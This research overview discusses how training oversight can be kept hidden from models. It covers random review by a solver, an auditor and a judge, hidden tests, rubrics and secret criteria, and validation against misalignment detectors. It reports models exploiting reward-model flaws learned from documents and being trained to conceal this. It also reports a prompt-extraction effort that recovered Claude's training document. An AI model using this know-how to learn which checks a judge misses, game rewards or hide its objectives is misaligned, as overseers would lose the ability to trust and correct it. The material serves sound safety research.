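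The post describes two further weaknesses. The agent may remove the restriction if it can rewrite its own program. And an action that reveals nothing by itself may reveal the secret when someone combines it with another record, so the post suggests a stricter condition that also takes the agent's inputs into account.

Christiano's reply is about how to train such an agent. A second network, the adversary, would try to extract the secret from the model's internal activity, and training would change the model until the adversary failed. This works when the secret varies, like the target that moved among four corners in Mammadov and colleagues' task, because the adversary can then beat chance only if the model's activity contains the secret.

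Facts about people don't vary in this way, and nobody can repeat the training process in worlds where people are different. An adversary trained to answer questions about people may learn the answers itself, so its success wouldn't show that the model contains them. If developers limit the adversary's training time or computing power to prevent this, the model may contain the facts in a form that the adversary is too weak to read. Christiano remained interested in whether some version could work, but other considerations put him off the approach.

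### Hiding a method and holding a key

Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows exactly how a cipher works, and they keep only the key secret. A key is a random number unrelated to anything else, and it is much easier to replace than a method, which people can often work out from its effects.

Facts about people and the training process resemble a security protocol. Christiano does sometimes hope that training, with other machine-learning systems taking part, can become too complex for the instrumental policy to predict. He compares this to holding a secret key or giving the defender more computing power than the attacker, rather than to concealing the protocol.

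The comparison is limited because a reward computed from a fixed secret reveals a little about that secret each time, whereas using a good cipher reveals almost nothing about its key. A fixed key can therefore leak, just as a fixed prize location does. Suppose a model trains repeatedly on the same 1,000 problems, and the developers check 10% of its answers. A shortcut earns the model 1 point, and a check that finds the shortcut deducts 15.

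If they always check the same 100 problems, a shortcut earns +1 on each of the other 900 and −14 on each checked problem. The model can recognise each problem from its wording, so training teaches it to take shortcuts on the 900. If the program instead chooses at random each time, a shortcut on any problem earns an average of

1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.5

and training discourages shortcuts everywhere. The number of checks is the same in both cases, but only the fixed list stays the same long enough for the weights to store it.

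*Policy restrictions and Secret keeping AI* reaches a similar conclusion from the agent's side. Its restriction causes the fewest problems when the secret is a random number generated for the purpose. Every value should be equally likely, and nothing else should depend on the number.

### Drawing the check after the answer

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of oversight that needs no lasting secret. One model, the solver, submits an answer or declines to. A second model, the auditor, flags the answer if it seems wrong. A judge, which may be a person or a more resource-intensive procedure such as a debate, reviews every flagged answer. The judge also reviews each unflagged answer with probability ρ. The program makes this random choice only after the answer and the auditor's decision are final, and neither model sees it.

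The answer can't depend on a choice that nobody has made yet. Unlike the agent in the two-door game, the policy has nothing to discover beforehand, and earlier choices don't help predict the next one as long as the random numbers are unpredictable.

Random review also guards against an auditor that stops working. Suppose an auditor can't tell right answers from wrong ones and earns 1 for catching an error, loses 0.5 for a false alarm and pays 0.1 for each audit. If a share p of the answers is right, an audit earns an average of

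(1 − p) − 0.5p − 0.1 = 0.9 − 1.5p

which is negative once p exceeds 60%. Training would therefore eliminate audits while up to 40% of the answers were still wrong. With random review, some of the errors that the auditor missed still reach the judge, and the program can penalise both models for them.

The checks must also make wrong answers unprofitable. Let G be the reward a solver loses when the judge rejects its answer, and Ω the extra reward that a wrong answer would otherwise bring, for instance by sounding persuasive. Wrong and right answers reach the judge with probabilities q_w and q_r, and the judge rejects them with probabilities d and f. If the solver has full control over whether its answer is right, the advantage of a right answer is

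G · (q_w d − q_r f) − Ω

When the auditor never flags anything, q_w = q_r = ρ. With G = 2, Ω = 0.1 and a judge that never errs, right answers then earn more reward than wrong ones if ρ is above 5%. If the judge rejects only half of the wrong answers and also rejects a tenth of the right ones, ρ must be above 12.5%.

A bad auditor can reverse the effect. If 60% of right answers reach this fallible judge but only 10% of wrong ones do, the bracket is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = −0.01, so the checks themselves favour wrong answers. Agarwal and colleagues stress that random review guarantees some chance of exposing every kind of error the judge can recognise, but doesn't guarantee that honesty brings a higher reward.

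A policy trained under random review can still learn about the checks. The average reward for wrong answers depends on how often checks occur, and if some subjects are checked less often, the policy can learn which ones. The design doesn't depend on hiding the rate, because a rate high enough to give right answers a higher average reward is still high enough once the policy has learned it. A larger weakness is that the policy can learn which errors the judge fails to recognise, since random selection only hides when the judge will check.

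Fewer checks also make overall quality harder to measure. The judge sees every flagged answer but only a fraction ρ of the others, so developers must weight each unflagged answer it sees by 1/ρ. When ρ is 5%, each of these answers counts 20 times, which makes the estimate noisy.

In their programming experiment, Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver and an auditor together and ran tests on every program submitted, so they have not tested random review. Adjusting both models' rewards during training reduced the share of responses that were wrong programs from 61.9% to 28.6%, partly because the solver declined more often. They did only one training run for each method.

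### Reading about the judge's flaws

A policy can learn a judge's flaws from text as well as from rewards. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested the effects of this using 52 invented flaws in RLHF reward models, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and penalising advice to see a doctor. The researchers had a language model write articles, company memos and other documents that presented the flaws as real, then trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents.

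They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws. They held out the other five, removing examples where any of the five could have applied and giving no reward for exploiting those flaws.

After training on the documents alone, the model exploited the flaws about as often as the original model had. After further training on 47 of the flaws, it also exploited the five held-back flaws, which it had seen only in the documents, much more often than before. When a news article in its prompt described a new flaw, the model sometimes exploited that too, and did so more often than when the article attributed the same sort of preference to another group, such as mathematicians. Models that were not trained on the documents exploited the held-back flaws far less, so what the model learned from the documents accounts for much of the effect. Results were similar when the flaws were split into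 trained and held-back sets in two other ways.

The stored facts had little visible effect until training rewarded the use of similar ones, so a developer who watched only the model's ordinary behaviour after the first stage would have seen little reason for concern. Keeping a flaw out of the reward doesn't ensure that the model will ignore it, because the model may learn about the flaw elsewhere and also learn a general tendency to do whatever reward models score highly.

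The experiment made this easy for the model. The documents stated the flaws outright, and the researchers trained the model to exploit nearly all of them. The results don't show how often ordinary training produces the same tendency.

Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal what it was doing, then asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data. All three found the documents, which made up only one in 10,000 texts in the main collection, and one researcher did so in 90 minutes. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work. Developers who want to know which facts about oversight a model may have learned should therefore search its training data as well as question it. That search would be harder if the facts were implicit in many texts instead of explicit in a few.

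### A document recited from memory

*Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that Richard Weiss was trying to extract the instructions in the prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 when the model produced about 14,000 tokens of text on its intended character and values. The text reproduced much of a document that Anthropic had not published. Weiss regenerated one response ten times and saw no difference except a missing parenthesis.

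Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce example text. Her confirmation matters because models sometimes invent instructions, and consistency doesn't rule that out. She said the extracted versions were not always completely accurate, though most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document".

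In January 2026, Anthropic published the full document as Claude's constitution. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens. The difference in length between the published text and the text the model recalled doesn't measure how much the model failed to recall, because Askell had said in December that the company was still revising the document.

Anthropic wanted the document's content in the weights, so its presence there isn't leakage. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude uses the constitution to write training data, some of which helps it learn and understand the constitution. The case still shows that a model can store a long text closely enough for an outsider to recover most of it before the developer has released it.

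A marking scheme that only the judge reads is less exposed, because the policy receives scores and not the scheme's wording. This protection weakens if developers also use the scheme to write example answers, or explanations of good answers, for the policy to copy.

### Measuring without training

Developers can also keep a check out of training and use it only to decide whether to accept the finished model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) shows why this matters with an example in which developers have a list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals they intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to the weights is enough to make a failing model pass.

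Suppose the developers add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. The easiest change is probably the small one that lets a misaligned model pass, so a model that passes is still only about 10% likely to be aligned. If they instead train without the test, discard any model that fails and start again with another method, the first model to pass is aligned with probability

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

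Only 18% of models pass, so the developers would have to train between five and six on average.

MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a phrase and pays the first who can. Bob advertises the phrase and the prize on a poster one street away, so anyone who walks by it can look up the translation before meeting him. Bob's test is the same as Alice's, but it doesn't distinguish French speakers from people who looked up the translation.

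The 50% figure depends on generous assumptions. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. A commenter adds that the methods may succeed or fail together. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the methods work or that none do. Discarding failures produces an aligned model 69% of the time in the first case and never in the second, an average of about 35%. In either case, the developers would eventually find a model that passed, and they might not know which case they were in.

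Developers who use earlier test results to choose their next method can still gradually overfit to the test, as competitors do by submitting repeatedly. MacDermott acknowledges this but considers the problem much smaller than when training optimises directly for the test.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects to treating training and validation as entirely separate. An ordinary training objective already contains many imperfect indicators of alignment, and the reply argues that some indicators are more useful in training and others when held back for validation. Developers may reasonably train on one check, but they then need a different one to test whether the training worked.

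### Comparing four designs

The table applies these distinctions to four common designs. A secret criterion is an unannounced rule that the judge applies to every task, whereas a rubric covers only one task.

| Design | Hidden fact | Fixed or redrawn | Do rewards depend on it? | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Test cases and their correct results | Usually fixed | Not if developers only measure with them | In training: results for repeated tasks. In measurement: a little with each decision based on a score |
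| Hidden rubrics | The points that earn marks on a task | Fixed for each task | Usually | The points for repeated tasks, and features that many rubrics share |
| Secret criteria | A rule that applies to every answer | Fixed | Yes, if they are meant to shape behaviour | The rule itself, or behaviour that satisfies it |
| Random checks | Which answers the judge will review | Redrawn after each answer | Yes, when a check leads to a penalty | How often checks occur, and which errors the judge misses |

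A secret criterion that sets the reward is the hardest of these to keep hidden because it applies to every answer, so every answer provides evidence about it. A rubric's details matter only when the same task or a similar one comes up again.

Whether that does harm depends on the judge's criterion. If the judge rewards accurate answers and can recognise them, the designers want the policy to learn the rule, so hiding it has no benefit. If the judge penalises a sign of dishonesty, such as an evasive phrase, the policy can stop using the phrase while remaining dishonest. Similarly, in Google's small training run, talk of hacking fell but hacking itself did not. Such a sign is more useful in a check that never affects the reward.

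Hidden tests and rubrics stay effective for longer if developers write new ones for each round of training, because the model's weights can't store answers to tasks that don't yet exist. But if the new tests are written in the same style as the old ones, the model can still use any clues in that style. Random checks don't require new material, but they need a judge who can recognise a bad answer.
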